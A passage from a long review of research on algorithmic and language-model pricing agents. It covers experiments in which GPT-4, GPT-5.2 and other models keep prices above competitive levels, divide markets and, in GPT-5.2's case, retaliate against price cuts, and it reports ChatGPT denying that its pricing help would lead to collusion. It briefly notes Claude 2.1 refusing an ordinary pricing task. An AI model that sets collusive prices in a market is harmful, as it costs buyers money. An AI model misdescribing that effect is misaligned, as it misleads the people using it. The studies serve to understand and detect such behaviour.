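B can do better by favouring some prices over others. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues calculate that B's best choice raises the average price to about 0.74 and splits the profit about equally. B then never charges less than about 0.37, and for any higher price p, it charges more than p with a probability of about 0.37/p. Every price from 0.37 to just below 1 earns A about the same, so B can adjust its prices slightly to make A prefer a price near the top of that range. B undercuts that price about 63% of the time.

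They also proved that prices are high whenever B earns at least as much as it would from uniformly random pricing, no matter how B sets its prices. But the proof guarantees B only about 0.01 per period, and the 0.74 figure comes from numerical calculation.

Neither seller needs to be making a mistake, because if A's algorithm also has no swap regret, neither can gain much by changing its algorithm. No swap regret means that A could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged it. If B undercut A in every period, B would profit at first, but A would then learn to charge less. The prospect of this deters B much as a punishment would, although A's algorithm only responds to A's own profit and B's ignores A completely. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that the definition of algorithmic collusion may therefore have to include strategies without explicit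 threats.

### Trading agents that hold back

Financial markets can produce high profits with or without enforcement. Traders who know what an asset is worth earn more by placing larger orders, but those orders move the price against them. Two such traders who form a cartel and place smaller orders earn one-eighth more in total than two who compete.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied reinforcement-learning traders and found two routes to high profits. In the first, which relies on price triggers, traders hold back until a price movement suggests that someone has traded too aggressively, then trade aggressively themselves, much as in Green and Porter's model. The second comes from biased learning. Random orders from other investors sometimes make a good large order lose money, and the traders give up on large orders after these losses.

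Tran and Yu reproduced the learning bias with Q-learners, whose trading ended up 86% of the way from competitive to cartel levels. When they forced one trader to place a larger order, its rival didn't react, and the trader gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Q-learners that counted only current profit limited their trading even more. The bias disappeared when the learners calculated what other orders would have earned. In a market with less random trading, rivals did respond to the larger order, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

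### Whether the distinction matters

In Hansen and colleagues' market, buyers pay 0.80 whether a cartel enforces that price or two programs have misestimated demand. Banchio and Mantegazza regard the linked estimates they study as a form of collusion, because the resulting prices look like those of a cartel that can't observe its members perfectly. Firms may also have little reason to correct such mistakes because, as Hansen and colleagues point out, sellers may jointly profit from software that ignores their rivals.

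But the cause of high prices determines which remedy works:

| Why prices are high | Would a cut pay? | What could lower prices |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals would punish a cut | No | Hiding prices or slowing responses |
| Learners abandoned low prices too early, or their estimates are linked | Yes | Calculating what other prices would have earned |
| Price experiments coincide | Yes | Continuing, independent experiments |
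| One seller reprices faster | No | Making sellers set prices at the same time |
| One seller draws random prices against a no-regret learner | Only until the learner adapts | No-swap-regret algorithms for both sellers |

Some of these remedies conflict. Hiding prices makes it harder for firms to punish a price cut, but learners need to see a rival's price to calculate exactly what their other prices would have earned. A regulator that hid prices to break up a cartel could therefore leave faulty learners stuck at high prices. High prices that result from a mistake are also more fragile than enforced collusion, because a single firm with better software can profit by undercutting its rivals, whereas under enforced collusion it would lose money.

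The distinction currently matters less in law. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues note that the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, has come to require an express agreement between sellers. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise describes tacit collusion as legal. On this reading, owners who never agreed on anything break no law, whether they use Q-learners that punish price cuts or UCB learners that misestimate demand. A future law might ban algorithms that make threats, or treat using one as communicating a threat. Either rule would cover the Q-learners but not the UCB learners.

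Jason Hartline and colleagues, among others, propose judging sellers by their swap regret instead, which avoids the question of threats. A cartel member would fail this test, as would a UCB learner stuck at the monopoly price, because each could have earned more by undercutting the prices its rivals actually charged. A regulator would have to test every seller, though, because in the example with random prices, A would pass and B would fail.

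## Language models as sellers that cannot communicate

Language models don't need the Q-learners' long training, so a shop could use one from the first day. Fish and colleagues tested whether two language-model agents would also keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. They ran their main experiment on GPT-4 in December 2023 and January 2024. They have since added tests, most recently on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

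### A test with one seller

Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only candidate that found the best price as a lone seller. After the first 100 periods, it earned 99% of the best possible profit in 96% of periods. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, once because its advice might "take advantage of consumers". Llama 2 failed to give its answers in the required format.

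The test rules out models that can't find a good price even when nothing else in the market changes. A model that passes may still misjudge a market where a rival keeps changing its price.

### Two prompts, two price levels

Fish and colleagues told the agents to maximise long-run profit and ended this instruction in one of two ways. In the profit prompt, they repeated the goal and told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". In the undercutting prompt, they invited "risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Neither ending mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

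Both sellers used the same prompt in each run, and each prompt had 21 runs of 300 periods. Under both prompts, prices over the last 50 periods were above the competitive level. Under the profit prompt, they were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and the sellers' profits were close to the monopoly level. The table gives averages for the undercutting prompt and for two later experiments.

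| Sellers | Average price | Price index | Average profit | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.689 | 0.48 | 0.286 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt that also prefers earlier profit | 1.685 | 0.47 | 0.283 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 0.70 | 0.272 | 0.43 |

GPT-5.2's average profit looks low for its average price of 1.79, since two sellers both charging that price would earn 0.325 each. Its median price was lower than the average, at 1.72, and its median profit was higher, at 0.292. A few runs with prices high enough to drive customers away would produce this pattern.

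The undercutting prompt includes a fact about demand that the profit prompt leaves out, and Asker and colleagues had found that giving Q-learners a similar fact lowered their prices. But GPT-4 already had this information. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents with each prompt whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, all 20 answers under each prompt were yes. The wording must therefore have changed how the agents used the information.

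Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand varied at random, when one seller had a better product, and when the two sellers had different prompts. In the market with different prompts, the agent with the profit prompt charged more, but the agent with the undercutting prompt earned more. Two sellers are still better off if both use the profit prompt than if both use the undercutting prompt.

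The second row of the table comes from an attempt to lower prices by making the agents impatient. The prompt included the statement that profit received sooner "is always preferred to profit received later", but prices hardly changed. This is a weak test of the theory, because any discount factor below 1 fits that instruction, and a factor of 0.39 is enough to sustain the monopoly price.

A shop owner could easily miss all this. In October 2024, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead the user to collude with other sellers, and it answered no.

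### What the agents wrote about price wars

The agents may have kept prices high because they expected a price cut to set off a price war. Their written plans from the 42 GPT-4 runs contain 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mention a price war. About 60% of those 239 come from runs with the profit prompt.

Fish and colleagues checked whether any of these sentences were plans to start a price war. They used an embedding model, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to phrases such as "Avoid a price war" than to phrases such as "Start a price war". The method also sorted 14 test sentences correctly, but eight of these were the phrases that defined the two categories.

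Only one sentence in 370 mentions a price war, so Fish and colleagues also sorted all the sentences into 20 groups by meaning. Agents given the undercutting prompt wrote relatively more about undercutting and exploring, while those given the profit prompt wrote more about keeping prices within a profitable range and reacting to the competitor.

A model's written plans don't necessarily guide its prices, so Fish and colleagues tested the link directly, with a method they call implantation:

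1. They returned a finished run to its state just before one of periods 2 to 13.
2. They replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about price wars from another run and erased its insights. One such sentence begins "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war".
3. They had the agent set a price and compared it with the price in the original run.

Over 3,024 restarts, the implanted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Both versions erased the insights file, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

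| Implanted sentences | Change under profit prompt | Change under undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Each kind of sentence had less effect when the prompt already encouraged the same behaviour. Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with the profit prompt tend to avoid price wars even when their plans don't mention them.

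The restarts show that the plans affect the next price, which cannot be learned from reading the plans alone. They are weaker evidence that the agents fear price wars, because all three implanted sentences about price wars also advise against cutting or undercutting. An agent could have followed that advice without considering how its rival would respond. The restarts also cover only single prices early in a run, long before the last 50 periods that produced the main results.

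In the experiment with impatient agents, plans were 1.8 times as likely to express concern about price wars as plans under the ordinary undercutting prompt, yet average prices were almost identical. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future made the agents think about it more, which offset the instruction to value it less. But the result would look the same if concern about price wars had little effect on prices.

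### How prices followed the rival's last price

Fish and colleagues also used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how each agent's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. For periods 101 to 300, the estimates are:

- profit prompt: price = constant + 0.484 × own last price + 0.103 × rival's last price
- undercutting prompt: price = constant + 0.280 × own last price + 0.022 × rival's last price

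Under the profit prompt, an agent charged about 0.010 less after its rival's price fell by 0.10, and about half of that reduction carried over into the following period. Under the undercutting prompt, the agent's price fell by only 0.002, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Fish and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment. Prices were higher under the profit prompt, where agents responded more strongly to their rivals.

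The estimated response is too small to count as punishment. A seller that cuts its price from the monopoly level to 1.66 for one period gains 0.074. If its rival then responds at the rate estimated for the profit prompt, the seller loses only about 0.026 before prices recover. The estimates average over whatever price changes happened in the runs, so a rival might respond more harshly to a large, sudden cut.

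A regression also doesn't show why an agent follows its rival's price, since ordinary competitors do so too. In this market, a seller that always charges the most profitable price for the current period lowers its price by about 0.04 when its rival cuts by 0.10.

### Bidding in auctions

The wording of the prompt also mattered in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid. Competition should push bids up to the item's value and leave no profit, while bidders who cooperate can keep their bids low and take turns winning. Banchio and Skrzypacz had earlier found that Q-learners collude in such auctions.

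One prompt included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other included a reminder that higher bids win more often. Each prompt had 12 runs. With the first prompt, each bidder earned 11.5% of the item's value per auction on average, so the winner paid about 77% of the value. With the second, each earned 0.6% and the winner paid almost the full value. The first result is well short of full collusion, in which each bidder could earn close to 50%. The bidders may also have simply followed the hint in their prompt. Fish and colleagues can't rule this out because they didn't repeat the analysis of plans or the restarts for auctions.

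### Dividing the market

Sellers of several goods can also cooperate by staying out of each other's way. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, gave two agents two goods, A and B, and had them choose how much of each to produce. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity that both firms supply. In the main setting, one firm makes A for 40 per unit and B for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. These numbers imply two very different outcomes:

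| | Both firms sell both goods | Each firm sells only its cheaper good |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each good | 63.3 | 70 |
| Total units of each good | 73.3 | 60 |
| Profit per firm | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' benefit per good | 1,344 | 900 |

The left column shows the one-period equilibrium, and the right column shows the division of the market, which is also what a single owner of both firms would choose. Either firm could gain 200 in one period by producing 20 units of the good it had given up. If the firms then competed permanently, the deviating firm would lose 356 in every later period, so the division can last if the discount factor is at least about 0.36.

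Lin and colleagues tested six models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each played against a copy of itself for 50 rounds without knowing when the game would end. The agents saw the last 15 rounds and kept files of plans and insights, as in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each good ended up with a single seller, and buyers' benefit fell to about 73% of the competitive level. Many of the models divided the goods between their two copies, but only a few restricted output enough to harm buyers.

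Each firm specialised in the good it made more cheaply, so efficiency could explain part of the division of the market. But GPT-4.1 agents also divided the market in a run where specialising would save almost nothing because the costs were 49 and 50.

The prompt may have encouraged the division, since it included advice that producing "a very low quantity - or even none" of a product might be justified, especially when costs were high. It didn't include advice to stay out after leaving, however, and Lin and colleagues report that no agent returned to a market it had left. They infer that the agents expected retaliation. Some of the agents' notes support this, including one in which GPT-4.1 planned to watch for "competitor re-entry in B or sudden retaliation". In another note, Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered returning to a good it had given up because its rival was producing less of it. Lin and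 colleagues didn't force an agent back into a market, so their experiment doesn't establish whether the rival would have retaliated.

This kind of cooperation would be hard to find in price data. Each good has only one seller, so investigators couldn't look for matching prices or undercutting. They would have to notice that a firm had stopped selling something it could sell at a profit.

### Studies in which prices fell

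In a small experiment, agents with the same profit prompt ended up competing. For *Policing an Invisible Handshake*, a report from the consultancy Keystone, Bagaria, Wai and colleagues tested GPT-4o and o3-mini, two OpenAI models newer than GPT-4. The second is trained to reason before it answers. Each model had eight runs of 3,000 periods, ten times as long as those of Fish and colleagues. Prices drifted down towards the competitive level. They reached it within 500 to 700 periods with o3-mini, but took longer with GPT-4o and sometimes hadn't reached it by the end.

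The length of the runs could explain much of the disagreement. If o3-mini needs at least 500 periods to reach the competitive price, a run that stops after 300 ends while the price is still falling. Whether buyers would benefit from the later fall depends on how often sellers reprice. At one change an hour, 500 to 700 periods take three to four weeks, but at one change a day they take well over a year.

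Bagaria and colleagues also suggest that more capable models compete more. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025), a set of economic tests for language models, provides some support for this. Its team includes all three researchers who ran the original experiment, and it uses the same duopoly and 300 periods. Its price index counts any run below 0 as 0 and any run above 1 as 1. GPT-4o scored 0.71, GPT-4.1 0.32, Claude 4 Sonnet 0.14 and GPT-5 0.04. GPT-5 therefore priced almost competitively without needing thousands of periods.

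GPT-5.2 doesn't fit this trend, since its average price in the original design gives an index of 0.70. But the two experiments differ in design as well as in model. Agents in *EconEvals* must call software tools to look up past prices and reread their notes, while the original design puts both in the prompt. Such details can matter a great deal, as Bichler and colleagues found when they changed how an agent received its market history. Greater capability doesn't always make people compete more, either. Fish and colleagues cite a study in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while those with weaker skills undercut more and earned less.

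GPT-4o's results are also hard to interpret because it found the best price in only a third of Bagaria and colleagues' single-seller runs. A model that often misses the best price when it is the only seller may reach high or low prices in a duopoly by mistake. This objection doesn't apply to o3-mini, which found the best price in every single-seller run.

High prices without communication have appeared not only with GPT-4 but also with GPT-5.2 and, in tests by Bichler and colleagues, with Gemini 3 Flash. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reuses the original prompt and memory files with models from four companies in one market and finds that mixing models does not by itself reduce collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on the original experiment to study remedies. The explanation for the high prices has been tested less on recent models. Fish and colleagues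 reran only the profit prompt on GPT-5.2, so the results of their prompt comparison, restarts and regressions still come only from GPT-4.

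## Whether language-model sellers carry out retaliation

Fish and colleagues inferred retaliation from how closely each seller's price followed its rival's and from what the agents wrote. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* repeats the price analysis with DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, and also interprets the result as retaliation. But ordinary competitors also follow a rival's price cuts. Tran and Yu calculate that in the standard test market, a seller that cares only about current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 units for each unit its rival cuts.

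They also produced the misleading pattern on purpose by running the design of Fish and colleagues with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and telling it that future profits don't count. An agent with that goal has no reason to punish a rival, yet the model's price followed its rival's last price with a coefficient of 0.21, twice the figure for GPT-4 under the profit prompt.

### Forcing a cut in a copy of the market

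Calvano and colleagues forced their Q-learners to cut prices after the learners had settled, so any later change came from the cut. Language models pick their words partly at random, so their prices might have moved anyway. Tran and Yu deal with this by comparing two versions of the same market:

1. They pause a running market and copy it, including both agents' histories and notes.
2. In the copy, they replace one agent's price with a lower one for a single period. The cut is either 10% or whatever earns the most in that period.
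3. Both versions continue for several periods with the same random draws, so the models give the same answers until the cut changes what they read.
4. They compare the rival's price in the two versions, and the discounted profit of the agent that cut.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.81 and the copy forces one of them down to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of the copy but 1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, a response of 1 per unit. The demand formula gives the cost of different responses to the first seller if it immediately returned to 1.81. Gains are in units of one period's competitive profit (0.223), with a discount factor of 0.95.

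| Rival's next price | Response per unit | Net gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1.81 | 0 | +0.18 |
| 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 1.63 | 1 | −0.24 |

The middle row shows an ordinary competitor, whose response already cancels the gain from a price cut. An unprofitable cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment, so Tran and Yu rely more on whether the rival responds more strongly than an ordinary competitor would.

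The pairing works well for models that the researchers run themselves. When they copied a market without forcing a price cut, the two versions gave identical answers 94 to 98% of the time. The figure was 23 to 45% for models reached through OpenAI's servers, which repeat random draws only approximately. This makes the results for those models noisier but doesn't bias them toward either conclusion.

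### Checks on the test

To find out whether the test would detect punishment, Tran and Yu told agents built on Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to hold the monopoly price and respond to a rival's price cut by charging the competitive price for one period. When a seller made the cut that was most profitable in a single period, from 1.925 to 1.66, its rival cut its own price by 1.72 times as much, and the first seller lost about two periods' worth of competitive profit. Q-learners in the same market responded with cuts about 1.3 times as large as the original, and the original cut lost money there too. The Q-learners also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, as Epivent and Lambin had found.

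Agents that cannot collude serve as a comparison. Most are the same models with the goal changed to maximising profit in the current period. If such an agent responds to a rival as strongly as the original does, the response is probably a habit rather than retaliation.

The last check multiplies every price and cost by ten. Demand at the rescaled prices stays the same, so the price index of any equilibrium, competitive or collusive, also stays the same. If an agent's index changes, that suggests the agent is following a fixed numerical rule. For example, an agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost charges 1.50 when its cost is 1, which is almost the competitive price. When its cost is 10, it charges 10.50, while the competitive price is 14.73, and its index falls from 0.06 to −0.94.

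### What small models learn from their training rivals

Tran and Yu trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, on the pricing game, using its profits as the reward. Their main method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), runs eight sessions in parallel and makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the group's average. Each answer also gets credit for later profits, with a discount factor of 0.9, so the model could in principle learn that a price war pays off later.

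The untrained model charged far more than the monopoly price and ignored its rival. After training, the researchers paired each model with its own copy and forced a 10% cut. These are the results from the first run of each kind:

| Rival in training | Price index against its own copy | Response per unit of the cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 0.06 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
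| A cheater | 1.16 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

In self-play, the model learned to add a fixed markup of 0.50. All but 2 of its 8,000 prices were exactly 1.50, and it kept adding 0.50 when the currency changed. The price cut lost money only because any cut from near the competitive price loses money.

The model learned to keep its prices high when trained against tit-for-tat, a strategy that copied the model's last price. When two copies of the trained model competed, each charged 2.00, twice the unit cost, and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. But neither responded when the other cut its price. Tit-for-tat never cuts first, so the model had learned to avoid retaliation but had never needed to retaliate itself. The results were the same in all three runs.

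The cheater is a scripted rival that charges the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cuts it by 10 to 25% in about half of all periods. It stops cheating for ten periods only if the model starts a costly price war by responding in the next period with a price at least 0.10 below both the competitive price and the cheater's price.

The model instead learned to copy the cheater's price, because matching a cut often let it undercut the cheater at a profit. After a typical cheat at 1.59, the cheater often went back to 1.925. By charging 1.59 against that price, the model earned 0.41 instead of the 0.34 it would have earned at the monopoly price. The model matched price rises just as fully as cuts. When two copies of the model compete, this rule makes a price cut costly.

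Pairs trained against tit-for-tat charged the same prices as pairs trained against the cheater and earned almost the same profits. A regression on past prices would not distinguish them either, because the prices hardly vary. When Tran and Yu put one model of each kind in the same market, both charged 2.00, but only the cheater-trained model retaliated.

Unlike most Q-learners, that model had learned a rule it could use with a new partner. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning and matched Q-learners from different training runs, the average price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

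### How thin the enforcement is

Tran and Yu count a high price as enforced if the copies respond to a price cut by lowering their own prices more than an ordinary competitor would, and the original cut clearly loses money. Copies of the cheater-trained model met this standard in four of nine runs, two of them only narrowly. With so few runs, the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

Three more pairs held a price of 2.00 and matched the cut, but the seller that cut first still gained from it. Each copy repeated the other's last price, as tit-for-tat players do, so the seller that cut first was the cheaper one in every other period. In the last two runs, prices collapsed to cost or below. In one, the copies answered each low price with a lower one. In the other, a copy occasionally priced at cost without provocation, and its partner followed.

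Even a pair of sellers that enforces its price deters only large cuts. In the first run, cuts of 2% and 5% were profitable, while a cut of 20% lost heavily. The price of 2.00 is above the monopoly price, so a small cut that the rival matches leaves both sellers better off. A seller that moved permanently to 1.925 would gain at any discount factor. A 10% cut roughly breaks even. It gains the seller 0.395 of a period's competitive profit, and being copied a period later costs 0.434. If the sellers then only keep copying each other's last price, the cut loses money only when the discount factor is above 0.91.

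The response also depends on recent history. When Tran and Yu held both copies at 2.00 for eight periods before the cut, a 10% cut was profitable in all but one of the Qwen3 pairs they tested from this kind of training. In four of the nine runs, including both runs in which prices had collapsed, the copies charged less than the competitive price when all prices were ten times higher.

After a price cut, Frick's deep-learning agents punished for one period, then responded to each matched low price with a slightly higher one until the old price returned. The language models had not learned to do this. In the enforcing pairs, most or all of the fall in the rival's price remained eight periods later.

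Two larger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and one from a different family, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, all learned to match the cheater, but only three of their nine pairs enforced high prices. Qwen3-0.6B learned the same matching rule when trained with PPO instead of GRPO. All three of its pairs enforced high prices, though one did so narrowly and failed when Tran and Yu repeated the test.

### The price war nobody tried

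A seller that answered every cheat with a price war would earn about 5% more over a 16-period training session than one that matched every cheat, even though each war costs 27% of a period's competitive profit. No language model learned to fight unaided, even against rivals that cheated more often or more deeply, where fighting would have earned up to 19% more than any alternative.

Tran and Yu calculate that a war early in a session would have earned about one period's competitive profit more than matching, so training would have reinforced it strongly despite the delay before the reward. But training can only reinforce answers that the model gives, and the models rarely tried a war. In each of the nine runs, the model tried it between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 answers to a cheat. Untrained models with up to 32 billion parameters tried it in at most 1.5% of answers. Once all eight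 sessions in a group give the same answer, GRPO has nothing to compare and the model stops learning.

Q-learners try every price on their list at random, and 49 of 50 learned to wage the price war regularly, but they had about 30 times as much experience as the language models. With an amount closer to the language models', one in 50 learned to do so.

Tran and Yu then replaced one in ten of the model's responses to cheating with a price war and trained the model as if it had chosen the war itself. In all four runs, the model learned to respond to cheating with a price war, and did so in 30 to 58% of the responses it chose itself. It did not learn this when they forced the wars but left them out of the training, or when they forced the war price in periods without cheating.

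After the model learned to wage a price war, it often did so only in circumstances like those of its training. In two runs, copies waged war mainly after a cut from the monopoly price, where the cheater's cuts had started, and only matched the same cut from 2.00. In another run, they fought early in a session but not in period 51, apparently because training sessions lasted only 16 periods and the prompt shows the period number. Only one of the four pairs fought a 10% cut from the price where it had settled. Forcing fewer wars, in three of every hundred answers, produced one pair that fought too readily. Its copies lowered their prices faster and faster, reaching zero in 38 of 40 sessions.

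### Prices copied from the prompt

Matching may have been easier to learn because the rival's last price appears in the prompt, while the war price doesn't. When Tran and Yu added the war price to every prompt as "Reference price: 1.34.", the untrained Qwen3-0.6B opened at exactly 1.34 in about half of its sessions. Twelve of 19 trained versions charged 1.34 in at least 90% of periods, instead of the price they had learned. This is anchoring, a pull towards whatever number is in view. The added line didn't teach the models to retaliate, since they charged the war price whether or not anyone had cheated.

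Anchoring also affects models that have not been trained in the market. Tran and Yu wrote a short prompt for six open-weight models and ran each model in two currencies. They ran one model with and without reasoning, the step in which it works through a problem before answering.

| Model | Price index | Price index, all prices ×10 | Responses that mention a price war or retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
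| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 | 15% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | 2% |

The change of currency moved every model's index except Qwen3-4B's by more than chance would. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, charged about 1.86 when a unit cost 1. When a unit cost 10, it charged about 14.30, although a proportional increase would have brought the price to 18.60. A researcher might have reported near-monopoly pricing from the first market alone but would have reported competition from the second.

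Almost none of these models retaliated. Only Qwen3-32B responded to the most profitable price cut more strongly than an ordinary competitor would, lowering its own price by 0.51 per unit of the cut. The version told to care only about the current period lowered its price by nearly as much, 0.48, so fear of future losses can't explain the response.

Language models that traded a financial asset also adjusted too little to the size of the market. When random orders from other investors become four times as large, a trader's best order is also four times as large, because each unit it trades moves the price less. Two Qwen3-8B traders raised their orders by only about 16%. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, the same pair scored −5.10 in the smaller market and 1.37 in the larger. Tran and Yu ran 140 tests on traders without instructions to punish, each of which averaged the rival's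 response over many forced deviations. The response was significantly above zero in two of the tests, about as many as chance would produce. These traders mostly earned no more than the competitive profit, so they had no collusive profits to protect by retaliating.

### GPT-5.2

One prompted model did retaliate. Tran and Yu gave GPT-5.2 the profit prompt and memory files from Fish and colleagues, set it to reason at length, and ran eight sessions of 100 periods. After a 10% price cut, the rival lowered its own price by 1.01 for each unit of the cut, where an ordinary competitor would have lowered it by 0.37. Even on the most cautious reading of the data, the response was above 0.77. A version that optimized only for the current period responded by 0.45.

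High prices were much less consistent. Two sessions settled at price indices of 0.75 and 0.88, with profits about 1.5 times the competitive level. Another settled so far above the monopoly price that the sellers earned only 61% of the competitive profit. In the other five, prices ended low, far apart, or still falling. Average profit was 14% above the competitive level, but results varied too much across the eight sessions to tell whether this was a real increase.

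It is also unclear how much a seller loses to retaliation when it cuts its price. Across all sessions, a seller that made the 10% cut lost about half a period's competitive profit, but the margin of error was larger than the loss. Tran and Yu then rebuilt the two sessions that had cartel-like prices and forced six more cuts in each. The rival matched the cuts in full, and the seller that cut lost an average of 0.28 of a period's competitive profit in one session and 0.41 in the other.

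Tran and Yu rebuilt one of these sessions with the same prices, history and plans, but changed the goal to current profit. The rival then followed the cuts by only 0.40 per unit, about what an ordinary competitor would do. The cuts still lost about as much, because the seller that made them also changed its own later prices. GPT-5.2 clearly retaliates when its goal includes future profit, and Tran and Yu classify this as punishment because of the size of the response. But these tests don't establish that the retaliation makes a cut unprofitable.

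Tran and Yu can't say why GPT-5.2 differs from the other models. Long reasoning alone doesn't explain it, since gpt-oss-20b at the same reasoning setting lowered its price by only 0.05 for each unit its rival cut. GPT-5.2 might behave differently without its memory files, but Tran and Yu didn't test this. They tested newer OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.5, only as traders, and didn't test leading models from other companies. They also didn't test GPT-4, which Fish and colleagues used, so the results don't show whether those agents would have retaliated.

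### Writing about price wars and waging them

GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, compared with 2% for the version whose only goal was current profit. It was the only model in which talk of price wars went with retaliation. Qwen3-8B with reasoning mentioned the subject in about 15% of its responses, but in two runs it lowered its price by only 0.25 and 0.38 for each unit of the rival's most profitable cut, no more than an ordinary competitor would. Qwen3-32B hardly ever mentioned price wars, although it responded most strongly of the open-weight models under the short prompt.

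An agent could have an explicit plan and not follow it. One of GPT-5.2's plans included an instruction to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", and nine of its 16 final plan files had some rule for matching a lower price. But in the rebuilt session, where only the goal had changed, the model still had the plan to match cuts and no longer followed it. Fish and colleagues found that changing an agent's plans changes its next price, but here one sentence about the goal had more effect than the plan.

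Traders that could message each other showed the same gap. Excluding messages sent when the asset had no value, two Qwen3-8B traders proposed acting together in about 80% of those Tran and Yu analysed. None of the messages contained a threat against a rival that traded too much, and neither trader responded when the other traded too much.

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, found a closer match between words and prices. They compared nine models in the same pricing game. They classified each agent's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral by its vocabulary, and classified its price the same way by whether it was below, above or close to the rival's last price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest profit index with two sellers (0.98), and its prices also matched its reasoning most closely, so it charged cooperative prices when it wrote about cooperating.

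The two findings are compatible. Lee and Park measured whether an agent that writes about cooperating keeps its price up while the market runs undisturbed. An agent can write honestly about cooperating and keep its price up, yet still fail to respond when its rival cuts prices. Lee and Park didn't force any price cuts, but they recommend testing agents against hypothetical moves by competitors, much as Tran and Yu did.

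In their markets with three sellers, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned every rival in its reasoning. But in a representative run, only one of the six possible links between one firm's past prices and another's later prices was statistically detectable. With GPT-5, all six were usually detectable, though such links don't prove retaliation.

### Cuts that last longer than one period

Tran and Yu's price cuts last one period, and in most tests they track the effects for only four to eight periods afterward. An agent that ignored a single cut but punished a long series would therefore appear not to retaliate. Conversely, an agent that passes the one-period test may still be easy to exploit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that Q-learners make a single cut unprofitable but lose to a rival that plans a longer sequence of prices. Nobody has calculated the best long-run pricing plan against GPT-5.2.

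Whether agents retaliate can also depend on market conditions. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) forced one power producer to change its bids in three simulated scenarios. In the two with low demand, the other producers' response made the change less profitable. In the third, with medium demand and limits on transmission, the others barely reacted and the producer kept its gain. An agent's retaliation in one test market therefore doesn't reliably predict what it would do in another.

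## Retaliation and forgiveness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

When an agent lowers its price after a rival's cut, it may be retaliating, competing normally or copying. The repeated prisoner's dilemma removes much of this ambiguity. A player that cared only about the current round would always defect, so one that cooperates until its partner defects must be responding to the partner. Researchers can separately measure whether a player starts by cooperating, how it responds to a defection, and whether it later cooperates again.

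In the usual version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

### Tit-for-tat and its weakness

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which computer programs played this game. Tit-for-tat did better than far more elaborate programs. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes it as nice, because it starts by cooperating; retaliatory, because it defects in the round after its partner does; and forgiving, because it cooperates again as soon as its partner does. It can never outscore its partner in a match, since it defects only after the partner has. But it earns 3 points a round with any partner willing to cooperate, and a partner that always defects outscores it only in the first round.

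Tit-for-tat's weakness is that it retaliates against accidental defections as well as deliberate ones. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A defects by accident in round 2. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect, with A's move first.

| Round | Both play tit-for-tat | Points (A, B) | B forgives in round 3 | Points (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 3, 3 | C, C | 3, 3 |
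| 2 (A's mistake) | D, C | 5, 0 | D, C | 5, 0 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 4 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |
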